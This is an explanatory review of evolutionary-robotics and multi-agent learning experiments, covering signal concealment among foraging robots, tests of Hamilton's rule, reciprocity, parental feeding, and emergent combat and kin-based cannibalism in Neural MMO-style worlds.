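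Relatedness and colony selection both made it worthwhile for robots to help others find food. By Hamilton's rule, signalling should spread among clones if the others gain more than the signaller loses. Unrelated robots selected by colony also had a reason to help, because a robot's genes reached the next generation only if its whole colony did well. Unrelated robots selected individually had neither reason to help. They tended to light up away from the food, yet in 17 of their 20 populations robots were still attracted to blue light.

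### Learning to hide the food

Attraction to misleading lights is puzzling, because selection should favour robots that ignore them. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked for the explanation in the first generations. They kept the same fitness function and evolved 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots for 500 generations.

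In one experiment, every robot's blue light came on at random half the time. The lights still revealed the food without any robot having to signal, because robots that could find the food gathered and stayed there. If six of the ten robots are feeding, for example, an average of three lights shine near the food and two in the rest of the arena. Within about ten generations, robots evolved to approach blue light.

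In a further experiment, the use of the light could evolve. To measure how much the lights revealed, Mitri and colleagues ranked the quarters of each robot's view from the brightest blue to the dimmest, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If *H* is the entropy of those four proportions and *H*ₘₐₓ is its highest possible value, the information is

*I* = (*H*ₘₐₓ − *H*) / *H*ₘₐₓ

This measure is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the same one, such as the brightest. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that value if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%.

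From then on, robots used their lights less, especially at the food, and the information fell steeply until about generation 46. By the end, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food. But 11.2% still did so more than half the time they were there, and on average robots remained slightly attracted to blue light.

### Why some information remained

Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against lighting up at the food weakens as more robots stay dark. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, and one that lights up there soon has rivals pushing against it. Once most robots stay dark, they respond less to blue light, so a robot that occasionally lights up attracts fewer rivals and loses little.

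Mutation kept producing robots that lit up. Eleven connections controlled each robot's light. Each connection was stored as eight bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of changing at birth, so about 59% of newborns would have at least one change in these connections. Many such changes would make little difference, but selection would have to remove the others in every generation.

The direct evidence for weakening selection is modest. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also reduced mutation a hundredfold halfway through a run. Robots then lit up at the food a third less often, but the information did not fall. Fewer harmful mutations made them better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, and together they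 gave off about as much light as before. Part of the information therefore came from the crowd itself, which a robot has to join to eat.

### Degrees of relatedness

Colonies of clones and colonies of strangers are the two extremes of relatedness. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each. They again selected individual robots by their foraging score. Each colony now had eight robots, only six of which could feed at once.

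The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones of different robots, and defined it as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, a colony of eight might have three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose a sender and a receiver, and the two are clones in 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 of them, so relatedness is 14/56 = 0.25.

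As relatedness rose, robots lit up more at the food and less at the poison, so their lights became a more reliable guide to the food. Foraging improved up to a relatedness of 0.75. In a comparison experiment with robots that could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to foraging.

The blind robots also provide the best evidence that selection caused the concealment. They gain nothing by hiding their lights, since no other robot can follow the lights. At a relatedness of zero, sighted robots' lights were less reliable than blind robots' lights. If the sighted robots had merely failed to evolve a useful signal, both groups' lights should have been about equally reliable.

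The total amount of light the robots emitted did not change significantly with relatedness. Populations that used more light foraged better when colonies were made up of clones, but worse when they were made up of unrelated robots. An observer who only counted signals could therefore mistake a misleading population for a cooperative one.

### Deception or concealment

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues described the light signals of unrelated robots as deceptive, and National Geographic reported on the 2009 experiments under the headline "Robots evolve to deceive one another". Mitri analysed the same kind of population in more detail and concluded that the robots were concealing information and had not evolved to deceive one another.

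The thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that leaves the receiver worse off than if it had not perceived the signal. By this definition, the evidence for deception is mixed. Strangers that could see blue light foraged worse than strangers that could not, which fits deception. But within a population, robots that were slightly attracted to blue light did at least as well as those that ignored it.

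Mitri attributes the lower average to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for the best responses. Those robots would lower the average by only about 2%, so they may not account for the whole 4.7% loss.

The main change is better described as concealment than as lying. By the end, strangers lit up more at the poison than at the food, but they lit up less everywhere than at the start, and the decline was greatest at the food. Their lights still gave a little information about where the food was. A robot that evolved to light up more at the poison, and gained because rivals went there, would be a clearer case of lying.

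### Swarming towards food that agents cannot sense

The robots could all see the red lights, so blue light only helped them choose between two places. In *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (Witkowski and Ikegami, 2016), agents could not sense food. About 200 of them moved through a cube-shaped world, 600 units on each side, whose opposite faces joined. Each had six sensors that detected only the signals of other agents within 100 units. Each agent's neural network controlled its direction and the strength of its own signal.

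There was no fitness function. An agent gained more energy the closer it was to the centre of a food source, and used energy to move and to signal. It bred when it had 10 units of energy, and died if it ran out or reached an age of 5,000 steps. The program placed each child at a random position so that families would not form clusters, and moved the food every 5,000 steps. To keep the population near 200, it also adjusted how much energy agents used.

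At first the agents wandered. After about 100,000 steps they moved in loose, constantly changing swarms, and later they packed tightly around the food. Their average distance from the food fell from about 400 units to between 50 and 300. In a comparison run without signals, agents stayed about 400 units away, roughly the average distance between two random points in their cubic world. Switching off an evolved population's signals broke up its swarms, and switching the signals back on restored them.

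Judging from the networks, this worked because almost all the swarming agents turned more sharply when they received stronger signals, so near a crowd they spun almost on the spot. Agents near food live longer and have more offspring, which makes crowds more likely there. An agent that stops wherever signals are strong will therefore often stop near food. No signal describes the food, but, like the robots' random lights, the signals reveal where the survivors are.

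Signalling uses energy, and an agent can follow others without signalling itself. To test whether free riders would spread, Witkowski and Ikegami silenced five agents in an evolved population by changing only the connections to their signal output. Within about 200,000 steps, the descendants of those five had replaced the rest of the population, and the swarms had disappeared. The result comes from a single run, but five unaltered agents among 200 would have only about a 2.5% chance of taking over by luck, so it is fairly strong evidence that silence benefited the individual. When the simulation continued, signalling eventually evolved again.

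In ordinary runs, signals weakened gradually but did not disappear. Mutations changed each connection by at most 0.05, so a fully silent agent rarely appeared in one step. Witkowski and Ikegami suggest that swarms whose signals became too weak lost out to other swarms, a limited form of group selection, but they did not analyse this further. The energy rules may also have helped signalling persist. An agent's gain depended only on its own distance from the food, so newcomers did not reduce its meal, whereas they could reduce a robot's. Signalling used energy, but agents had little reason to hide the food.

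### Telling others about distant food

Agents in these experiments signalled from where they were, whereas a honeybee's waggle dance tells other bees in the hive about flowers far away. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues studied how such communication begins. A sender and a receiver moved around a circle with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the receiver could perceive its signal only when both were in the nest.

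Bernard and colleagues used a fitness function under which both agents benefited from honesty. It scored each pair by the fraction of the last 20 steps in each 100-step trial that the receiver spent at the food, averaged over five trials with the food at a different site each time. A receiver that always went to the same site would score at most 0.2. In each of 40 populations, 1,000 pairs evolved for 25,000 generations. Pairs that could communicate reached an average of 0.472, while those that could not stayed near 0.2.

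The sender could vary the strength of its signal, but it did not use a different strength for each site, contrary to what Bernard and colleagues expected. Fixing the signal's strength hardly changed the average score. Shifting when the signal began significantly lowered scores in 38 populations, and changing how long it lasted lowered them in 21.

Timing had begun as a cue. A sender that finds food close to the nest can return sooner than one that finds it on the far side of the circle. If a sender returns at step 10 from one site and at step 20 from another, a receiver in the nest can tell the sites apart by how long it has waited. On average, a population's score rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing began to vary with the food's location.

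Populations could also evolve to use signal strength, but much more slowly. When Bernard and colleagues made senders move at a constant speed in one direction, so that timing revealed nothing, all 40 populations evolved different strengths for different sites. They took 42 times as many generations as the other populations to rise above 0.2. Their final average was 0.510, about 8% higher than that of the populations that used timing. Part of that advantage may have come from the forced movement, which took senders past every site without the need to evolve a way of searching.

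Populations that used timing never switched to signal strength. Like the robots that marked poison, they kept an adequate code because it would have been disrupted if only the sender or only the receiver had changed. The codes that evolved first were therefore the easiest to reach but not necessarily the best.

### Shared interests and fitness functions

Honest signals can also evolve without a fitness function. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues, 2016), simulated robots bred whenever two came close together, and each birth caused the death of a random robot. Evolved equations, not neural networks, controlled the robots. Each robot received its own position and one number from its nearest neighbour. In 99 of 100 runs, the robots evolved to send numbers that indicated where they were, which helped them meet. Both robots gained from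 meeting, so neither would have benefited from misleading the other.

| Condition | What evolved | Fitness function |
|---|---|---|
| Clones, or colonies selected as a whole | honest signals about food or poison | yes |
| Strangers competing for room at the food | mostly concealment, with misleading lights and a little remaining information | yes |
| Sender and receiver scored together | honest signals about distant food | yes |
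| Robots looking for mates | honest signals about position | no |
| Foragers whose food did not run short | signals that drew agents together near food | no |
| The same foragers after free riders joined them | no signals, until signalling evolved again | no |

Whether signals were honest or misleading depended more on whether the sender gained or lost when the receiver responded than on whether the experiment used a fitness function. However, the robots that hid food all evolved with a fitness function, and neither world without one made agents compete for room at the food. These experiments therefore do not show how much agents would conceal if they had to share limited food and could reproduce only by gathering enough energy.

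## Helping relatives and strangers, 2010–2024

The signalling experiments could show that relatedness matters but could not test Hamilton's rule precisely, because the amount of food a robot might lose by lighting up near it depended on how many rivals arrived. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, designed a task in which they could themselves set the cost and benefit of helping.

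### Robots that could share their food

Eight simulated robots searched a square arena, 50 centimetres across, for eight food items. A robot collected an item by pushing it to a strip along the one white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connections and three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared each item it collected. A robot that kept an item gained *c* points. If it shared, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split *b* points equally. With *c* at 1 and *b* at 4, for example, a robot that shared gave up 1 point, and each of the others gained four-sevenths of a point.

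Waibel and colleagues mixed clones to set relatedness, as in the signalling experiments. Relatedness was 0 in groups of strangers, 1 in groups of eight clones, and about 0.25, 0.54 and 0.75 in three kinds of mixed group. The researchers combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the four positive levels of relatedness. They evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. A robot's chance of leaving offspring was proportional to its points.

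By Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. The first robots had random networks and shared about half of what they collected. The shared proportion rose close to 1 where *r* was above *c*/*b* and fell close to 0 where it was below. At the lowest *c*/*b*, robots shared nearly everything if they were related at all and almost nothing if they weren't.

The cases where *r* equals *c*/*b* show more exactly where the switch happens. If both are 0.25 and keeping an item is worth 1 point, sharing it gives the others 4 points, of which clones of the sharer receive 1 on average. Sharing then neither helps nor harms the spread of the sharer's genome, so the amount of sharing should drift at random. In these populations it averaged around half, and it varied more than ten times as much between populations as it did where *r* and *c*/*b* differed.

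Derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that mutations have small effects and that the effects of different genes simply add up. Waibel and colleagues mutated thousands of evolved robots and found that neither assumption held, although the rule still predicted the outcome. Over 40% of single mutations of moderate size changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and nearly 60% had effects that depended on whether the robot carried another mutation. About two-fifths of the mutations that changed how much a robot shared also changed how well it foraged.

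The payoffs, however, were as simple as possible, with each shared item adding the same number of points whatever the other robots did. Van Veelen reports agreement that the classical rule works under this condition. The experiment shows that the rule can hold with complicated genetics, but doesn't test it with complicated payoffs. Sharing also required less skill than most kinds of help. It was easy to evolve because it took one output neuron and many of the first robots already did it.

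### Freeing a stuck partner

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, studied a kind of help that robots had to evolve. Two robots foraged in a space 1 metre square whose opposite edges joined. Now and then a robot became stuck and turned from green to blue. It stayed stuck for 2,000 steps on average if left alone, but only 400 if its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there. A helper therefore gave up about 400 steps of foraging, plus the time to get there, and saved its partner about 1,600. Robots bred in proportion to the food they gathered.

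In ten populations of 100 robots, each robot was paired with a clone of itself, while in ten others it was paired with a random member of the population. After 500 generations, robots paired with clones had evolved to stop foraging to free a stuck partner. Robots paired at random foraged well but hardly ever helped.

Some help happens by accident, when a robot wanders close to its partner. To measure this, André and Nolfi retested the best robot from each population with a stuck partner that it could not see. Clones helped about four times as often when they could see their partner as when they could not. Strangers helped less than a sixth as often when they could see their partner, so they had evolved to keep away. They may have done so to avoid collisions rather than to save the time that helping takes. André and Nolfi note that collisions set a robot back, because it has trouble separating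 from an immobile object.

### Why reciprocity rarely gets started

Helping a stranger can still benefit the helper if the stranger returns the favour. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) write in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* that the game theory literature suggests individuals who meet repeatedly will come to help those who help them, but that the models often make strong assumptions about what individuals remember.

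André and Nolfi gave their robots the memory that reciprocity needs. An extra input neuron gave each robot the fraction of times its partner had helped it when it was stuck. The partner stayed the same throughout a trial, so robots didn't have to recognise individuals. Ten populations of unrelated robots evolved with this memory for 2,000 generations. They helped no more than robots without it, to within statistical error, and how much they helped didn't depend on their partner's past help. They also gathered slightly less food, probably because the extra input disturbed their networks.

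André and Nolfi wanted to rule out two explanations, that the networks were too simple for reciprocity and that reciprocity brought no benefit in this world. They therefore bred a robot called Reciprocator by rewarding it for helping when the memory neuron was active and penalising it for helping otherwise. They also bred a Selfish robot, which almost never helped, and a Helper, which always did. The table gives each robot's average payoff with each kind of partner.

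| Robot | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

A lone Reciprocator among Selfish robots earns 147 while the others earn 152, so selection removes it. With a Reciprocator as partner, however, it earns 173, and a Selfish robot earns only 160. If a fraction *p* of the population are Reciprocators and the rest are Selfish, the Reciprocators do better on average when

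13*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

which means when they make up more than about 28% of the population. André and Nolfi put the threshold at 27%.

Reciprocators can pass this threshold by chance if they arise often enough. André and Nolfi modelled populations in which a single mutation could turn any of the three types into another. Populations of 100 alternated between mostly Reciprocators and mostly Selfish robots, while populations of 10,000 settled into a mixture with a Reciprocator majority. When the researchers added about one Reciprocator per generation to evolving populations of robots, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

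Reciprocity never became common in the populations left to evolve by themselves. A few robots helped more when their memory neuron was active, but they left relatively few offspring. Some were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat. Others ran into it and couldn't get away, or took too long to help. Selection usually improves a clumsy new behaviour because even the clumsy version brings some benefit. Reciprocity brings none until many others reciprocate, so selection removes the clumsy versions before further mutations can improve them. Signals are hard to evolve for a similar reason, since they are useless until others respond.

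To estimate how many mutations would turn a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator, André and Nolfi bred such reciprocators while keeping them genetically as close as possible to the Selfish robot. The 62 they obtained differed from it at 25 positions in the network on average, and the closest differed at 15. They conclude that the change takes at least 15 mutations, but the search shows only that changes at 15 positions are enough. It may have missed a shorter route, though ten populations did not find one in 2,000 generations.

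Reciprocity did not evolve even when the robots started out helpful. In populations that began with only Helpers, selection reduced helping before any robots evolved to help selectively. Reciprocity also failed to evolve when robots had clones as partners half the time for 1,000 generations and then only strangers for another 1,000.

### When both partners would gain

Cooperation can fail to start even when both partners would benefit and neither has to trust the other to return a favour. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, gave pairs of simulated robots a choice of prey. A robot hunting alone earned 50 points for a hare and nothing for a stag, but two robots that caught a stag together earned 500 points each.

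Populations of robots that already hunted hares began to hunt stags together in only 1 of 30 runs, and in that run stags made up less than 30% of the catch. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a single gene for preferring hares or stags, all 30 runs switched to stags. The robots with neural networks had to evolve a way to coordinate as well as a new preference. In the successful runs, they evolved to circle around each other, so that each kept its partner in view while both moved towards the prey.

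Pairs of clones did better, but they too switched to hunting mainly stags in only 6 of 30 runs. Engineers who evolve teams of robots often make them clones to encourage cooperation. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues explain in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) that high relatedness can partly make up for a conflict between a robot's interest and its group's. There was little such conflict in the stag hunts, and most populations lacked coordination.

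Reciprocity occurs in some animals. *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* also describes a simpler rule of helping anyone after being helped by someone. This rule doesn't require an animal to remember who helped it. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity could start where some cooperation already exists for other reasons and brings a larger return when others cooperate too, but their experiments did not test this.

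### Parents that feed their young

Both kinds of helping robot evolved under a fitness function. Winfield compares such experiments to animal breeding rather than natural selection. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used no fitness function in their grid world of up to 2,500 agents. Their program also did not favour helping relatives, unlike the reward in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), which was based on genetic similarity.

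An agent can give 20 units of energy, the amount one plant provides, to a neighbour it is facing. This is two-thirds of the 30 units that a birth uses.

Whether feeding a child is worthwhile depends on how easily infants survive. Suppose 30% of them reach adulthood without help. Spending 20 units of energy on births then produces 0.2 surviving offspring on average, so feeding an existing child is better only if the meal raises that child's chance of survival by more than 20 percentage points. If 90% survive without help, the meal would have to add more than 60 points, but it can add at most 10.

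Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants, defined as agents under 100 steps old, in three separate ways. They reduced the energy infants got from plants, made some of their attempts to eat fail, or made some of their attempts to move fail. They ran 20 seeds per setting, each for 500,000 steps. They measured benefit by how much longer agents lived if they had received food as infants.

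Agents fed one another more, and favoured their own offspring more, in runs where this benefit was larger. Both trends were statistically significant for all three handicaps. The table shows the share of the variation between runs that the estimated benefit accounts for, with both measures of feeding on a logarithmic scale.

| What varied | Amount of feeding | Selectivity towards offspring |
|---|---|---|
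| Energy infants got from plants | 31% | 14% |
| Infants' success at eating | 14% | 4% |
| Infants' success at moving | 30% | 25% |
| All runs together | 25% | 12% |

If the logarithms are natural, an extra 10 percentage points of benefit went with about 24% more feeding but only about 2% more selectivity. Most of the differences between runs must have other causes, such as chance events early in a run or errors in the estimated benefit.

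The estimate is biased. An infant that dies at step 20 has had far less time to receive a meal than one that lives through all 100 steps of infancy. Infants that live longer are therefore more likely to be fed, and the calculation could show a benefit even if the meals did nothing. The bias is probably largest in harsh worlds, where more infants die early. Blocking half the meals at random and comparing the infants' later lives would give a less biased estimate.

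Better evidence comes from comparing feeding across runs, which doesn't rely on lifespans. Runs with more feeding also had more selective feeding, and selectivity accounted for 71% of the variation in the amount of feeding. If agents had evolved to feed any neighbour, the extra meals would not have gone disproportionately to their offspring.

### Living near kin and recognising them

Taylor-Davies and colleagues ran comparisons in which either newborns were placed at random or agents could not tell which infants were their own. Random placement weakened the link between benefit and feeding more, partly because agents that could not recognise their offspring could still see which neighbours were infants. Since children normally appear next to their parents, an agent that fed any infant nearby would often feed its own. With random birthplaces, an agent could recognise its child but would seldom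 meet it. Staying close therefore gives agents both the chance to help relatives and a rough way to identify them.

According to *How does altruism evolve?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), a review of published models by Kay, Keller and Lehmann found that living in local groups favours altruism only if it makes neighbours related. How far agents travel can also evolve, and for reasons unrelated to kinship. In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (Montanier and Bredeche, 2013), more altruistic agents travelled further than less altruistic ones when food was scarce, although theory predicts that altruists should stay near their relatives. The researchers suggest that the food supply and the number of surviving agents also affected how far they went.

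Taylor-Davies and colleagues describe their result as the first demonstration of kin selection emerging in a continuously evolving population of neural-network agents. Altruism had already evolved without a fitness function in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (Montanier and Bredeche, 2011), where agents left part of their food uneaten for others. They left about twice as much when the program favoured genomes similar to an agent's previous one, but the researchers had added this preference for kin themselves.

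The feeding world supports only part of Hamilton's rule, because relatedness between parent and child was close to 1 in every run. If each child had two unrelated parents, relatedness would be one half and the benefit would have to be more than twice the cost. The cost may also have been low at times, because no agent can reproduce when the population is at its ceiling, so a well-fed parent then loses little by giving energy away.

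Some of this feeding may not have been altruism. A parent that feeds its young may have fewer births but raise more offspring to adulthood, which increases its own reproduction if only offspring that reach adulthood are counted.

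## Neural MMO and agents trained by reward, 2018–2025

Neural MMO is a simulated game world in which many agents, up to 128 at a time in the first version, look for food and water and can kill one another. It resembles Polyworld in these respects, but its agents learn from a reward and do not reproduce or inherit anything. Joseph Suarez developed the first version at OpenAI, then continued the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The name refers to massively multiplayer online games, in which many people play in one lasting world.

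### Food, water and combat

The world in *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) is a map of square tiles. Stone blocks agents and lava kills them. An agent gains 5 units of food by stepping onto a forest tile, which then turns to scrub and has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each time step. It gains 5 units of water by stepping next to a water tile, and water never runs out.

An agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health, and uses one unit each of food and water per step. When either runs out, the agent loses one unit of health per step, or two if both have run out. An agent that finds nothing dies after about 37 steps. A forest tile takes 40 steps on average to regrow but supplies enough food for only 5 steps, so each agent needs at least eight tiles to survive. An agent survives easily alone but has to compete when there are many others.

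Agents can attack in three ways:

| Attack | Damage | Range in tiles | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 | none |
| Ranged | 2 | 2 | none |
| Mage | 1 | 3 | the target cannot move for two steps |

Each unit of damage also moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A single melee attack kills a healthy agent and can give the attacker as much food as two forest tiles. Suarez and colleagues made this attack too strong on purpose, to check that agents would learn to keep their distance, and the agents did. As in Polyworld, the designers gave agents both the ability to attack and a reason to use it.

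### A reward for staying alive

Each agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. Training changes its network to increase the discounted total,

*R* = Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps ahead and γ is 0.99, so that later rewards count slightly less. An agent with 50 steps left to live has a total of about 39.5, and one with 100 steps left has about 63.4. In the next major version, which Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) describe in *Neural MMO v1.3*, an agent receives −1 when it dies and nothing before. This also encourages long life, because a penalty further ahead counts less. For the same γ, the two rewards rank any two lifetimes in the same order.

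The program creates every new agent. At each step, if there is room, it adds one at the edge of the map and picks the agent's network at random from a fixed set. Suarez and colleagues call the agents that share a network a "species". The training algorithm updates each species' shared weights using the combined experience of all its members.

A species whose members die young gets as many new agents, on average, as one whose members live long. The networks do not mutate, and none displaces another.

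### Larger populations and more species

An agent's results depend on how good the others are, as with coevolving predators and prey, so Suarez and colleagues held tournaments instead of comparing average lifetimes. They trained agents in worlds that held up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, with one species for every 16 places, then put the species from two of these experiments into one world. Agents from the larger populations always lived longer. Because the number of species rose with the number of agents, the tournaments do not show which of the two helped.

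The researchers trained agents on a single fixed map and recorded where they went. Agents that trained among more competitors explored more of the map. A single species tended to follow one long path away from the edge, while eight species took many shorter paths and mostly kept to different regions. In the 2020 paper, separation between species increased as their number rose to eight, but with 32 species the agents had already used up the available ways of exploring.

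Suarez and colleagues explain that an agent cannot outdo others of its own species, because whatever one learns, they all learn. A species therefore tends to settle where there is enough food for all its members. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a set of maps showing where agents went, with no numerical measure of separation. The pattern was also less clear when agents could gain from attacking each other.

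Even when each world had a different map and populations of every size explored well, agents from larger populations did better in tournaments, so exploration alone does not explain the results. Suarez and colleagues think that agents from small populations had learned habits that failed under stronger competition. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment without combat, in which the researchers trained populations of up to 4, 32 and 256 agents. Agents from the smaller populations fed only near their starting places. When the researchers put them in a larger population, they overcrowded the area and starved.

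### Fighting among agents rewarded only for survival

By 2021 a Neural MMO world could hold 1,024 agents. It also contained characters that followed fixed programs. Some fled when attacked, some fought back, and others hunted agents. Agents that defeated these characters gained armour and combat experience, but the reward was still −1 for dying.

Agents on the smaller maps learned to forage and explore first. They then learned to fight one another, and their average lifetime fell. Finally, they learned to pick out the characters that never fought back, which were a safe source of armour. Suarez and colleagues compared trained agents with programs written by hand, each competing against copies of itself:

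| Agents | Lifetime when they could not attack | Lifetime when they could | Kills per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, small maps | 132 | 52 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten, small maps | 252 | 77 | 0.69 |
| Trained, large maps | 356 | 57 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten, large maps | 3,224 | 426 | 0.71 |

The trained agents averaged about one kill each. Since each death has at most one killer, this suggests that nearly all of them died in fights. Trained agents that could attack had lifetimes 61% shorter on small maps and 84% shorter on large maps than trained agents that could not.

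Rewarding each agent for its own survival therefore did not produce a population that survived for long. An agent can live longer by killing a rival, which gives it the rival's supplies and removes a competitor for food, but it is worse off when its neighbours do the same. The 2019 tournaments support this explanation, because populations that had trained with combat easily beat those that had only foraged. Yaeger suspected that a similar dilemma caused the waves of fighting in Polyworld, where aggression could spread by inheritance, whereas in Neural MMO it arose through learning alone.

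### Teamwork and trade

Agents learned teamwork far less readily. Suarez and colleagues trained 128 agents in teams of four that shared their rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers stopped teammates from attacking each other and added a reward for attacking outsiders. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs. The researchers did not find this strategy sophisticated, and concluded that robust cooperation might need new methods.

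Suarez and Isola's *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* describes eight professions, each of which makes things that others need. An agent has to buy what its own profession cannot make. Because the rules create this need for trade, buying and selling in such a world can show whether agents learn to use a market, but not whether they would have invented one.

From 2021 the project also ran public competitions. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports on a contest with over 1,600 submissions, in which teams faced opponents they had not met in training. The best entries used mostly standard reinforcement learning, adapted to the game. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a contest between 16 populations, with specialisation and trade added to the game. The scoring gave points for kills, so the winning team's aggressive play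 is not evidence that fighting helps agents survive.

The organisers of the following contest postponed their planned team objectives because the available training software could not easily handle them (*Neural MMO 2.0*, 2023). Each agent instead received its own task, such as reaching a place, learning a skill or earning money in the market. In the final, agents from nine submissions shared the same worlds, and the two winning entries completed about 25% of their tasks, compared with 6.4% for the organisers' own agents (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

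Both winners had removed their agents' ability to give away items or gold. One pointed out that the competition took no account of teamwork, and the other had judged such gifts a poor choice in most cases. The third-placed entrant rewarded agents slightly for making gifts, but they completed only half as many tasks as the winners' agents. The entries differed in too many other ways to attribute this gap to the reward. Because the winners had made giving impossible, their agents' lack of generosity is weak evidence about whether generosity can emerge.

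Longer-lived agents also tended to complete more tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings across 86 submissions. Task completion also depended on the opponents. The highest-scoring entry completed 17% of its tasks when all 128 agents were copies of its own, and 25% in the final against mostly weaker rivals.

Researchers have since used Neural MMO mainly to test training methods. In *Meta MMO*, Suárez, Sullivan and kywch (2024) turned it into a set of smaller games, some for individuals and some for teams, and trained a single network to play several of them.

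### A reward that counts copies of genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Neural MMO's agents learn to survive, whereas natural selection favours genes that survive and reproduce. They gave agents genes and offspring, and designed a reward to match. If each agent has *N* genes, the kinship of agents *i* and *j* is

*k*(*i*, *j*) = (number of genes that are the same in both) / *N*

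At each step, a living agent *i* receives

*r*(*i*) = Σⱼ *k*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum covers every agent alive at the next step, including itself. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies it leaves behind:

*r*(*i*, final) = Σₙ γⁿ*K*ₙ

Here *K*ₙ is the agent's total kinship with the agents alive *n* steps after its death, starting at *n* = 0. An agent with five living relatives that have exactly its genes receives 6 per step while it lives, counting itself. If γ is 0.9 and the five live on indefinitely, its final reward is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If its death frees enough food to keep the family at eight instead, the final reward is 80, so an agent can earn more by dying at the right time.

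This reward depends on a family's size, whereas natural selection depends on how well the family does relative to others. Suppose a family grows from 20 agents to 30 while the only other family grows from 20 to 60. The first family's reward per step rises by half, but it is losing in evolutionary terms, because evolution is a change in shares of the population and its share has fallen from a half to a third.

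### From attacking everyone to inheritance by cannibalism

In the simpler of two worlds, five founders with different genomes start on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent eats one unit of food per step and can give birth when it is between 5 and 40 steps old and has more than 20 units. It passes 10 units to its child, whose single gene is an exact copy of the parent's. Two attacks kill an agent, and the killer gets half of the victim's food. Agents that don't starve or get killed die at about 50 steps old.

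The gene identifies an agent's family but does not describe its network, and there are no mutations. During training, the program assigns one of five networks to each family, and reinforcement learning trains each network on the experience of all the agents that use it. An agent's inputs include its kinship with each neighbour it can see, so it does not have to work out who its relatives are.

Abrantes and colleagues describe four phases of training. In the first, agents learned to stay alive and to attack any agent they met. In the second, they became good enough at finding food to reproduce. As families grew, relatives met more often and killed one another more than at any other time. In the third, agents learned to spare their kin while still attacking strangers, and average lifespan reached its highest level. In the fourth, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill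 and eat them. Average lifespan fell again, but the population grew.

Such deaths can help a family. An agent that is too old to breed and has 12 units of food will eat most of them if it lives out its last ten steps. If a young relative kills it at once, the relative gains 6 units, more than half of what a newborn needs from its parent. Abrantes and colleagues tested the effect by blocking all attacks within one family in 90 trials. The family ended up smaller than when its members could eat one another. In the same test before the fourth phase, it ended up larger, so the benefit depended on who ate whom.

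Abrantes and colleagues saw this sequence most clearly with a substitute reward that counted the food relatives collected, which gave agents quicker feedback. With the original reward, the same phases appeared less smoothly. Some families learned faster than others, and when the slower ones caught up, they disrupted the population twice. The researchers called these disruptions the First and Second Family Wars.

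Abrantes and colleagues wrote kindness to kin into the reward, so it did not evolve in this world. An agent that kills a healthy relative loses reward, and training will tend to stop it once it can predict the loss. The parental feeding that Taylor-Davies and colleagues observed was not rewarded in this way. The cannibalism in Abrantes and colleagues' world is more informative than the kindness, because the agents were rewarded only for their family's prosperity and found a way to achieve it that looks like aggression.

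The researchers also compared their method with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many networks with random differences and shifts towards those that score best. When the two best families from each method shared a world, the families trained by reward consistently drove the others to extinction. This fits Nolfi and Floreano's point that learning can use far more information than selection. But the researchers tested only one evolutionary algorithm, and it was not designed for worlds where rivals keep changing.

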